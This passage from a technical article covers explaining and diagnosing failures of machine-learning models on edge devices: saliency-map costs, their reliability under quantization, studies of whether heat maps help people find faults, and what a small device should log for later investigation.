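| Plain CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Shrunk to 6 × 6 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Only the strongest cell kept | 1.18 | 1.65 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Shrunk to a single cell | 1.37 | 1.44 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

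A map shrunk to a single cell has the same value everywhere, so it ranks the patches in no meaningful order and provides a baseline for the tests. The average class score was about 2.3 on the original pictures. Deleting patches in an uninformative order reduced it to an average of 1.37 over the test, and CAM's order reduced it to an average of 0.97, so CAM clearly ranked the patches better than chance.

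The combined fidelity score is harder to interpret. It ranks each setting on a scale from the worst to the best of the 67, so 0.94 does not mean that a map is 94% correct. It also counts deletion twice, because one of its three equally weighted parts is the average drop in the class score during deletion, which is nearly the same as the starting score minus the deletion area. In all the settings that Dehghani and colleagues list, the average drop and the deletion area add up to about 2.3. This double counting explains why the 6 × 6 map has a fidelity of only 0.77 even though its insertion result was narrowly the best.

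The stability test compared each picture's original heat map with the one produced after shifting the picture by a few pixels and adding a little noise. Identical maps score 1. The single-cell map scored 1.00 because a constant map cannot change, but its fidelity was only 0.05. Choosing a method by stability alone would therefore select a map that contains no information.

The network was only 66.8% accurate. Always answering "mole" would have worked about as well, because ordinary moles make up two thirds of the collection. A map can still faithfully describe a poor model, but no doctor checked whether these maps highlighted anything medically relevant.

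Dehghani and colleagues did not time anything on a physical microcontroller either. On the computer they used, the forward pass and CAM together took about 45 milliseconds for a batch of 16 pictures, and applying a threshold to the maps added about 0.01 milliseconds. The absolute times do not transfer to a small chip, but the ratio plausibly does, because CAM needs only 28,224 multiplications here, compared with tens of millions for the forward pass.

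### Computing gradients with three kilobytes

Gradient saliency normally needs much more memory than CAM because common software such as PyTorch keeps the output of every layer until the backward pass is finished. *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) reports that these outputs take 3.4 megabits (about 425 kB) for a small image network with about 590,000 weights. Storing only what the backward pass uses reduced this to 24.7 kilobits (about 3.1 kB).

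Convolutional and fully connected layers need no stored outputs for this purpose. Their outputs matter in training, which has to calculate a gradient for every weight, but saliency only concerns the effect of the input, and the weights are enough for that. The remaining layers need very little:

- A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its gradient is 0 or 1, so one bit per value is enough.
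- A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The gradient flows back to the position of that value, and two bits identify one of four positions.

The smaller figure follows from the sizes of the layers:

| Layer | Values | Bits per value | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First max-pooling | 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 | 2 | 16,384 |
| Second max-pooling | 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 | 2 | 8,192 |
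| ReLU | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Sum | | | 24,704 |

Bhat and colleagues describe this as a 137-fold reduction. Part of it probably comes from comparing different number formats, because the layer outputs add up to about 3.5 Mb if each takes 32 bits, whereas the new design uses 16-bit numbers. If both used 16-bit numbers, the reduction would be about 70-fold. The network also has unusually few ReLU layers. Many networks have one after every convolutional layer, which here would add 98,304 bits and bring the total to about 15 kB. That would still fit on most microcontrollers.

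The same hardware can run two variants of saliency, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. DeconvNet removes negative gradients at each ReLU layer and ignores the signs from the forward pass, so it doesn't need the ReLU bits. Guided backpropagation removes negative gradients and also uses the forward-pass signs. Both methods' maps show only features that raise the score, so they are less suitable for finding what suppressed a detection.

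Bhat and colleagues simulated the method at a clock rate of 100 MHz on three FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. Running the forward pass and computing the explanation took 50 to 72% longer than the forward pass alone. They did not measure these times on a board. Their design keeps the weights and intermediate values in a separate memory chip, which a typical microcontroller lacks. The 3.1 kB is therefore only the additional storage, and a microcontroller would also need room for the gradients of the layer it is working on.

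### Measured costs

Even SHAP can be practical on a single-board computer. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) describes a temperature-prediction model that ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 in a South African cold store for apples. Every five minutes, the model predicted the next temperature from recent readings. If the prediction was outside −0.5 to 1 °C, the Pi calculated SHAP values using a gradient-based method and 100 reference records. A prediction took 228 milliseconds, and an explanation took another 195.

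The explanation was built on many gradients, yet it took less time than one prediction. Taguta and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the software framework rather than to arithmetic, and a framework can process many samples in one batch. The number of forward passes is therefore a good measure of running time on a microcontroller, but less so on a computer that spends most of its time on overheads. The program occupied 727 MiB of RAM, more than a thousand times as much as the microcontroller in Dehghani and colleagues' budget has. Taguta and colleagues measured this before SHAP ran, so how much memory the explanation needs is unknown.

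The choice of model can matter even more than the choice of device. Tolay timed TreeSHAP on the intrusion detectors, using a Windows PC:

| Model | Time to explain 5,000 records | Time per record |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 300 trees with up to 8 levels | 1.5 s | 0.3 ms |
| Decision tree, up to 20 levels | 5.6 s | 1.1 ms |
| Random forest, 150 trees with up to 20 levels | 700.8 s | 140 ms |

The random forest took 476 times as long to explain as XGBoost, although their F1 scores on a balanced test set were nearly equal (0.983 and 0.984). TreeSHAP's running time rises steeply with the size and depth of the trees, and the software implementations also differ. The gap was smaller for single records, at 126 milliseconds for the random forest and 3.3 for XGBoost. This comparison is more relevant to a device that explains one alarm at a time. A developer who compares only accuracy and prediction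 speed could choose a model whose predictions take too long to explain. Tolay warns against treating these times as edge measurements, since a small gateway would be slower.

A device can save work by explaining only some of its predictions, but it may then leave out the events that the model misses. Taguta and colleagues computed explanations only after the model predicted a temperature break, which happened 631 times in 5,619 cycles, so any break the model missed got no explanation. Tolay tested a similar rule, explaining only the records that a model classified as attacks. On the balanced test set, this saved about half the work but explained none of the missed attacks. Explaining only uncertain answers, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, also left out nearly all the missed attacks, because the models were usually confident when they missed one.

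Covering 95% of the attacks that XGBoost missed required explaining every record with an attack probability above 0.65%. This saved 23% of the work on the balanced set and under 3% on the original data, where most records were attacks. At the warehouse, the camera's fatal output was "clear", so a rule of explaining only detections would have produced no explanation. Storing suspicious inputs and explaining them later would take less work.

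XAIedge, a system by Siddique and colleagues, aims to make the computationally demanding methods practical by using less exact multipliers that consume less power. They report that it roughly halves the power for integrated gradients, Shapley values and a third method that imitates the model with a simpler one. They ran the software on Google's cloud service Colab rather than on an edge device, using a server processor, a graphics card and a TPU (Google's AI chip), and estimated the TPU's power consumption from a circuit simulation.

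Explanations were slow even on this hardware. Integrated gradients for ten inputs to MobileNetV2 took about 31 seconds on the server processor and about 1.3 seconds on the TPU. Approximate arithmetic made no method noticeably faster, and it changed some of the heat maps in unpredictable ways. Siddique and colleagues found that one level of approximation suppressed important features and a more exact one highlighted irrelevant features, while the coarsest level worked well. Their reported correlations for the maps all fall between −0.005 and 0.025, too close to zero to show whether the approximation preserved an explanation.

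### Explaining on a server

A server can compute an explanation that the device cannot, if it receives enough information. Roy and Singh's explanation service takes requests that contain the input, the model, the device, the lowest acceptable fidelity and the longest acceptable wait. To diagnose a failure, the server also needs the exact deployed build and the device's answer. It can then check that the build gives the same answer on that input before computing an explanation.

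The input is the largest part of the request. The sensors in the apple store use LoRaWAN, a long-range radio network whose messages hold roughly 50 to 200 bytes. A record of 39 four-byte measurements takes up 156 bytes and may fit into one message. A small colour picture of 96 × 96 pixels takes up 27,648 bytes and would need more than 100 messages. Compression would reduce that number, but it can change a neural network's answer, as it did in Cidon and colleagues' phone tests, so the server might not be able to reproduce what the device computed.

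A finished CAM is far smaller. At one byte per cell, a 7 × 7 map takes up 49 bytes and could fit in a single message. It therefore makes sense for a camera with a slow radio to compute the map itself, send only the map, and keep the picture in local storage for later. Lehnert, Gawantka and colleagues (2024), in *XplAInable*, list similar choices for a smoke detector. It can send the sensor reading, the predicted class, or both, with or without earlier readings. Sending only the class keeps the message short, but the server then has no sensor data from which to compute an explanation.

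With a fast connection, the server can often reuse earlier explanations. XaaS, Roy and Singh's service, caches the explanations it produces. For each new request, it converts the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content, and searches for a similar stored input. It reuses the stored explanation if the inputs are close enough, the model gave the same prediction for both, and the explanation has a high enough fidelity score. If the model has changed since the explanation was stored, XaaS first tests the explanation on 15 altered copies of the new input.

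Roy and Singh tested the service, XaaS, in factory inspection, a vehicle fleet and patient monitoring. It found a reusable explanation for 72% of requests overall. The share was lowest, at 68.5%, for the vehicles, whose surroundings vary most.

| Where the explanation comes from | Average time | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| XaaS, with cache | 42 ms | 0.923 |
| Nearby server without cache | 68 ms | Not stated |
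| Cloud | 95 ms | 0.945 |
| The device itself | 127 ms | 0.941 |

Fidelity here measures how closely the explanation's simple formula predicts the model's outputs, so the numbers are not comparable with Dehghani and colleagues' scores. The 127 milliseconds for the device is surprisingly low. Roy and Singh also give it as the time for a LIME explanation, which they say needs more than 1,000 model evaluations. That is about 0.1 milliseconds per evaluation, whereas the Raspberry Pi in the cold store took 228 milliseconds for one prediction. Very small models and large batches could account for some of this difference, but the figure is a poor guide to how long LIME takes on an ordinary edge device.

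Caching also helps the smallest devices very little. XaaS creates picture embeddings with CLIP, a network far too large for a microcontroller, so the device has to send the picture before the cache search can begin. The cache therefore saves only the server's computing time. Roy and Singh say that devices with less than 1 GB of RAM may struggle with the service's client software.

### Does reusing explanations suit failures?

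A cache works best when similar inputs recur, but failures often involve unusual ones. When nothing in the cache resembles an input, XaaS computes a new explanation. The operator still gets a correct result, and the longer wait is acceptable in an investigation.

A failure that looks ordinary is more dangerous. The frame with the worker in the dark coat shows mostly the same floor, walls and door as thousands of frames of the empty gate, and the model predicted "clear" for all of them. The embeddings may well be close enough for a match. XaaS would then show the engineer an explanation map made for a frame without the worker. Requiring the two predictions to agree would not prevent this, because the model predicted "clear" for both frames.

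The fidelity requirement should catch this, because under Roy and Singh's definition the old explanation must be faithful for the new input. However, their published algorithm runs its test on 15 altered copies only if the model version has changed. Otherwise, it only compares the stored fidelity score with the required minimum, which doesn't show whether the explanation fits the new input. They report average fidelity over all requests, with no separate result for misclassified inputs, so a small number of badly wrong explanations could go unnoticed.

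An operator can avoid the problem by turning off the cache for any input that belongs to an incident, since a fresh explanation takes seconds or minutes on a server and investigations take days. Reuse becomes helpful again once the engineer has properly explained the worker's frame, because a search for its neighbours may find other people the camera missed.

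## Can an explanation be trusted as a diagnosis?

An explanation can correctly identify what the model relied on and still leave the cause of a failure unknown. Suppose the warehouse camera reports a person at an empty gate, and the heat map is brightest on a yellow stripe on the floor. The engineer paints the stripe grey in the stored frame and runs the same build again. The score for "person" falls from 0.83 to 0.12, while painting over an equally large patch of wall barely changes it. The map is faithful, because the model did rely on the stripe.

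At least three root causes fit that result. The training photographs may have shown such stripes mostly next to people. Quantization may have made the values that separate stripes from legs too coarse. Or the site may have repainted the floor last week in a pattern the model had never processed. To tell these apart, the engineer has to search the training photographs for stripes, run the full-precision model on the same frame, and look up when the false alarms began. The heat map narrows the search to stripes but cannot replace any of these checks.

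### Does the map depend on the model at all?

Even a convincing heat map that outlines a person may reveal little about the model, because an edge detector, which only marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines people without using a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to expose explanation methods that do little more than detect edges.

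The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map after each step. A map that describes what the network learned should change as the learning disappears. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it gets more than 95% of them right, which it can do only by memorising them, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

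Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. It is one of the methods that Bhat and colleagues' low-memory hardware supports, so a method can need little enough memory to run on a small device and still be unsuitable for finding corrupted weights.

Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, although the ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. An engineer who compares two such maps by eye could miss that the model behind one of them is broken.

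*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the verdict on guided backpropagation. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so the outcome depends partly on the task. Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model and concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a pass shows only that the map changes with the weights. The map could still be wrong about how the model uses the picture.

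### Which faults can a map reveal?

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known successful diagnosis. It examined two classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were highly accurate. For some horse pictures, the neural network's heat map covered the horse and rider, while the older model's was brightest in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the picture's source.

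About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the tags were there because a program had gathered the images from Flickr, a photo site where horse pictures often had a copyright watermark. The test pictures came from the same source, so accuracy on them could not expose the fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

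This fault was unusually easy to see because the tag was small and well away from the horse, so the bright spot was clearly in the wrong place, and the second classifier provided a map for comparison. The editing experiments then showed that the tag changed the answer, which a heat map alone could not establish.

The neural network had a less visible fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes, and found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity and the aeroplanes fell into distinct clusters. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Padding is part of preprocessing, so a device that pads pictures differently from the training code could fail in the same way.

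In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and compared the resulting maps to find out which faults maps reveal in general. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Planted fault | How the team created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
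| Misleading background | Every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | They swapped 10% of the training labels | Maps closely resembled those from correct labels (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | They reset layers of a trained network to random values | Guided backpropagation and related methods hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar input | Networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects received pictures of clothing | Maps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

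In the last test, maps that looked alike could rank the pixels quite differently. For plain gradients, a network trained on digits and one trained on clothing produced maps with an SSIM of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was 0.001. Adebayo and colleagues tested only unfamiliar pictures, but they put preprocessing mismatches in the same category, which would include the warehouse camera's pixel-range error. A sensible-looking map therefore doesn't rule out a preprocessing fault.

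In these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted, but an investigator usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) simulated the investigator's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the planted signal to a new picture changed these models' answers in more than 85% of cases, but changed normal models' answers in fewer than 10%. They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal.

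The table shows the results for the tag and plain gradients.

| Task | SSIM with the ideal map, model relies on the tag | SSIM with the ideal map, model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and for dog breeds slightly more strongly. Sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to make a tag stand out. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

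All the methods struggled with the blurred background, which is worrying for edge devices because dirt or condensation on a lens is a similar fault. Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that maps for pictures without the planted signal do not reliably reveal that a model depends on it. That conclusion is somewhat debatable, because the faulty and normal models' gradient maps for bone age did differ, with an SSIM of only 0.37. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown faults of this kind. But an investigator with a single model has no fault-free version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps would not show that the tag caused it. The comparison is more practical after a bad update, because the previous build may still exist.

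### Why two runs can disagree

LIME and sampled SHAP can produce different explanations for the same input and model. A picture divided into 100 segments has about 10³⁰ combinations of hidden and visible segments, of which LIME might sample a thousand. Each run samples a different thousand, so it fits a slightly different formula.

*Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (Balve and Hendrix, 2024) reports that running LIME five times on one mammogram produced substantially different maps. SHAP's maps varied less, and Grad-CAM's do not vary at all because it involves no sampling. The paper shows the variation in pictures of a single case but does not quantify it, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how large it usually is.

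Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Suppose the door frame at the warehouse has an average LIME coefficient of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. In about one run in ten, the coefficient will be negative, and the door frame will appear to be evidence against a person instead of for one. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 takes 16 times as many forward passes. On a device that needs 100 seconds for the original 1,000 passes, 16,000 would take nearly 27 minutes.

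Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws, makes every run identical. This is useful for an audit, but it hides the uncertainty without reducing it. A repeatable map can also be uninformative, like the single-cell map that scored perfectly for stability.

### Does the original model's explanation fit the quantized one?

Engineers often compute explanations on the original 32-bit model because it is already on a workstation and ordinary tools support it, but the quantized model can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, if compression changed a scoring formula from 0.5a + 0.5b to 0.9a + 0.1b, the score would still be 1 when both inputs equal 1, but the first input's contribution would rise from half to nine tenths. Real quantization usually changes each weight slightly, but the changes can add up over many layers.

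Explanations that rely on gradients have another problem with integer models. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the edges. The exact gradient is therefore useless, and software has to calculate gradients on a floating-point approximation of the model. CAM and LIME need only forward passes, so an engineer can run them on the deployed model itself.

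In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) trained five image networks to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, then compared the networks' explanation maps before and after reducing the weights to 8 and 4 bits. The table gives the 8-bit results. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern. The overlap is the area shared by the brightest 20% of each map, divided by the total area those regions cover.

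| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.384 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.228 | 0.143 |

For the last two networks, LIME's most important regions before and after quantization matched little better than chance, since two random selections of 20% of a picture would have an overlap of about 0.11. These are also the smallest networks and the most likely choices for an edge device. At 4 bits, EfficientNet-B0's LIME correlation fell to 0.109, while DenseNet161's remained at 0.984.

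Some of the decline may be sampling noise, because Rabbi and colleagues did not report how much LIME varied between runs on the same model. The Grad-CAM results are more reliable, and Rabbi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kerkouri and colleagues that also found EfficientNet-B0 particularly sensitive. However, the experiment quantized only the weights. Microcontrollers usually also quantize the values between layers, which adds the clipping errors described earlier, so explanations could change more on a real device.

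The quantized models' own maps did about as well in deletion and insertion tests as the original models' maps, with a few exceptions. For DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, the gap between insertion and deletion results was 0.368 at full precision and 0.364 at 4 bits. Quantization therefore need not make a model harder to explain, as long as the engineer explains the quantized model and not the original.

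The difference was largest for the pictures that matter most in an investigation, those that the original model classified correctly and the quantized one did not. For these pictures, the average Grad-CAM correlations were all negative, from −0.05 down to −0.63 at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues infer that the quantized models had switched to different parts of the picture. Some of the negative correlation could instead come from the class chosen for each map. If each map was computed for its own model's answer, one shows the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak, and in a two-class task evidence for one class tends to be evidence against the other.

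Other kinds of compression also change explanations. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, tested pruning, which removes weights or channels, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Among pictures that the networks classified correctly, the brightest point of the map was inside the object 80% of the time for the original network, 75% after pruning and 67% after distillation to a fiftieth of the size. Training the small network to match the large one's maps as well as its answers raised the distilled network's figure to 79%. However, a map whose brightest point is outside the object may still be correct, because the smaller network may have come to rely on the background.

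Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure what quantization changes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) quantized ResNet image models from 32 bits to as few as 2. On an established benchmark, the models appeared to rely more on shape as precision fell, but on the paper's own benchmark they became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

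The household-robot study described earlier found that explanations helped untrained people, but those explanations were sentences about what the robot had been doing. Heat maps leave much more to interpretation. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model.

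Participants firmly rejected models with wrong training labels or reset weights, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model that relied on backgrounds, giving it a median rating of 2 or 3 depending on the explanation method. Most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. People can check a dog's breed for themselves, but they would have more trouble checking a prediction about a pump's vibration and might then rely more on the explanation.

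The 2022 study was larger, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. It also included a control group that saw only predictions. Among participants who received no warning about possible faults, the faulty model's median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 with heat maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who received a warning, only TCAV led to a clear rejection, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as a striped pattern, affects the output, so it works only if someone already suspects the right concept.

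Adebayo and colleagues did not find that heat maps made people trust a faulty model more than predictions alone did. There is better evidence that people draw conclusions an explanation cannot support. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the explanation of a model as evidence about real relationships in the data, such as why customers leave. An engineer who orders new training photographs because of a bright stripe on a heat map makes the same mistake.

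Wang and colleagues also simulated data with known relationships. Explanations were often right on average but sometimes badly wrong, even for accurate models. The errors came mainly from correlation between inputs. In a cold room, for instance, temperature and humidity may rise together whenever someone opens the door, so one model can rely on temperature and another on humidity with equal accuracy.

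### Checks before relying on an explanation

An investigator can test an explanation in several ways, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run the recorded input through the deployed build and compare the score with the one in the log. If they differ, an explanation of this run does not apply to the failure.
2. Repeat a sampling method such as LIME with at least five random seeds, and disregard any region whose sign or rank keeps changing.
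3. Compute maps for similar inputs that the device handled correctly. If the stripe is just as bright in those, its brightness does not explain the false alarm.
4. Randomise the weights in a copy of the model and recompute the map. Compare the rankings of the scores as well as the pictures, and reject the method for this purpose if little changes.
5. Remove the suspected feature from the input, then add it to another one. Try several fillings, such as grey, blur and a piece of the surrounding floor, because the edit can itself confuse the model.
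6. If the training data are available, train several equally accurate models and compare their explanations, which Wang and colleagues found to be a useful test of reliability. If all the models rely on the stripe, the cause is probably in the data. If only one does, the investigator should look more closely at that model.

For the worker in the dark coat, the first check would reveal a workstation that still had the old preprocessing. The frame might score 0.87 there, compared with 0.31 in the log. That mismatch would be a better clue than any heat map, because both runs use the same model and frame and differ only in the preprocessing code.

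## What should a device record while it runs?

After a failure, an investigator can use only what someone decided to record beforehand. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes Robotic Black Box, a logger that runs separately from a robot's other software. It reads the messages between the robot's parts and saves only the types that a developer has configured it to save. If the developer of the warehouse camera had not chosen to record the signal to the gate, the engineer could not have ruled out the gate controller.

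Reynolds (2024), in *Automated provenance collection of runtime model evolution to enable explanation*, tried to spare developers from choosing what to record. His software automatically records changes to a program's internal description of the system it controls, along with their causes. It barely slowed the programs he tested, but it keeps its records in databases that no microcontroller could hold, so someone still has to choose by hand a short list of what a small device should record.

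The table shows a possible 32-byte record for the warehouse camera, which writes one after every forward pass.

| Item | Question it answers | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Time and running record number | When did it happen, and are any records missing? | 8 |
| Build identifier | Which model, preprocessing code and settings were running? | 4 |
| Input summary: average brightness, contrast, eight-bar brightness histogram | Did the model receive an ordinary picture? | 10 |
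| Score for "person" | What was the model's answer, and how close was it to the threshold? | 1 |
| Sensor state: exposure, temperature, supply voltage, fault flags | Was the camera working properly? | 5 |
| Signal sent to the gate, and the gate's actual position | Did the gate respond correctly to the answer? | 1 |
| Latest human command | Did a person override the system? | 1 |
| Checksum | Is the record undamaged? | 2 |

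The camera should compute the input summary from the pixels that enter the model. The contractor's error was in the preprocessing, so a summary of the raw frame would have looked normal.

The build identifier can be the first four bytes of a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the firmware file and the settings. Someone can forget to change a version number, but the fingerprint almost certainly changes whenever the file does.

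A device may need more than one byte to record a human command. For example, an investigator trying to learn why Waymo's remote agent answered "No" in Austin would need the question and the picture the agent saw, as well as the answer.

### What fits into 1 MB

Suppose the camera runs ten forward passes a second and has 1 MB (1,000,000 bytes) of flash for its log. A raw greyscale frame of 96 × 96 pixels takes up 9,216 bytes, so saving the frame from every pass would fill the log in 1,000,000 ÷ (9,216 × 10) = 10.9 seconds.

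| Stored for each pass | Size | Time until the log is full |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frame | 9,216 bytes | 11 seconds |
| Record of the size that ML-EXray writes | 0.41 KB | 4 minutes |
| Summary from the table above | 32 bytes | 52 minutes |

Qiu and colleagues used their tool, ML-EXray, to log an image classifier on two Pixel phones. The tool can record inputs and outputs, processing times, memory use, and sensor readings such as orientation and ambient light, which engineers then compare with a reference run. Logging added one to three milliseconds per frame but used more than 3 MB of memory. That is too much for a microcontroller, though one could use the same record format. Recording the output of every layer produced 44 to more than 400 MB, depending on the model, so it is practical only in offline tests.

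Even 52 minutes is too short for the warehouse investigation. The jump in brightness came more than two days before the gate closed on the worker, and 32-byte records for that whole period would take up about 60 MB. The camera can cover it by keeping logs at several levels of detail:

- 200 KB for one averaged record per minute, which lasts 4.3 days
- 300 KB for one record per pass, which lasts 16 minutes
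- 500 KB for 54 raw frames from suspicious moments

The averages would preserve the jump in brightness, and the raw frames would allow replay. On a chip with 1 MB of flash, the log must share space with the firmware and the 300.6 KB model, so this plan needs a separate memory chip.

### Counters instead of records

Nordic Semiconductor, which makes low-power radio chips, offers software that saves far more space by not keeping individual records at all. After each forward pass, the application gives Nordic Semiconductor's *nRF Edge AI Observability Library* the model's scores for all classes. The library adds them to running counts and does not store the input. The counts include:

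- how often the top-scoring class changed from one given class to another between consecutive passes
- how often each class's score fell into each range, such as 0.9 to 1.0
- how many passes in a row a class stayed on top, which separates steady detections from flicker
- how certain the answers were

One measure of certainty is normalized entropy. For N classes with scores p₁ to p_N that add up to 1, it is

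H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln N

Normalized entropy equals 1 when all classes have the same score and approaches 0 as one class's score approaches 1. For the person detector, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1, while 0.02 and 0.98 give 0.14.

With two classes and ten ranges per histogram, these counts take up 296 bytes. At ten passes a second, they can summarise a day's 864,000 passes, while storing a 32-byte record for each pass would take nearly 28 MB. By default, the device sends the counts once a day to the monitoring service Memfault. If it has no connection, it keeps counting, and its next report covers a longer period. Memfault's software adds about 5 KB of flash and 1.5 KB of RAM, according to a Nordic-sponsored article by Novel Bits.

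The library is recent and still changing. It first appeared in Nordic Semiconductor's *Release notes for Edge AI Add-On v2.2.0*, and version 2.3.0 added the count of consecutive passes. The current documentation describes a single metric that combines that count with the score histograms.

According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Model lifecycle and observability*, gradual changes in the counts over weeks or months are typical of drift, for example in the surroundings or in how people use the product. A sudden, lasting change right after an update suggests a preprocessing problem. If the product misbehaves after an update but the counts look normal, the fault is probably in the code that processes the model's answer. Nordic offers these patterns as starting points and gives no figures for how often they lead to the right cause.

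At the warehouse, the counts would probably have changed after Tuesday's update. But the library labels each report with a model number and version, and builds 1.3 and 1.4 contain the same model. The operator would also need the firmware version to link the change to the contractor's work.

The counts could not show what happened to the worker. If she stood under the gate for three seconds, she accounted for 30 of the day's 864,000 passes, and the counts don't show when those passes took place. Nordic's example code keeps the counters in RAM, so a restart also erases the counts since the last upload.

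### Buffers and triggers

A circular buffer is a fixed block of memory in which each new record overwrites the oldest, so it always contains the most recent seconds or minutes. A trigger stops the device from overwriting them. The device should keep recording for a while after the trigger and then protect the whole sequence, because a recording can otherwise miss part of the incident. Cruise's first clip, for example, ended too early to show the car dragging a pedestrian.

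Event data recorders in cars work in a similar way. They typically save a few seconds of data around a crash, triggered by a sudden change in speed or the firing of an airbag. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) calls the car and haulage industries the largest users of black boxes outside aviation. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for these recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021.

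A trigger based on a change in speed can miss a serious accident. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h and they move on together, the car slows by only 30 × 70 ÷ 2,070 ≈ 1 km/h, less than under ordinary braking. Other triggers can also miss accidents.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the threshold | Uncertain answers | Confident errors |
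| Rapidly changing answers | Objects the model cannot identify | A steady wrong answer |
| Unusual brightness, temperature or vibration | Sensor faults, changed surroundings | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Crash or restart | Software that stops working | Wrong answers that raise no error |
| Jolt, motor overload or emergency stop | Physical accidents | Near misses |
| Button for staff | Anything staff notice in time | Failures that nobody sees |

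Crashes and restarts are the easiest failures to detect because the software has stopped. Memfault's *Nordic nRF Connect SDK Integration Guide* shows developers how to make a device report restarts and save a core dump, a copy of its memory at the moment of a crash.

A model that is confidently wrong may not set off any trigger that depends on its scores. The worker in the dark coat scored 0.31, so a trigger for scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would have saved the frame. A score of 0.02 would have marked the gate as clearly empty, and the trigger would not have saved the frame. Tolay's intrusion detectors were also usually confident when they missed an attack.

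The device therefore needs at least one trigger that doesn't depend on the model. At the warehouse, this could be a rise in the gate motor's current, which happens when something blocks the gate, or a press of the emergency stop button. Either signal would have to reach the camera before the buffer overwrites the frames that show the failure. If the buffer holds 11 seconds of frames and someone needs 15 seconds to run to the button, those frames will be lost.

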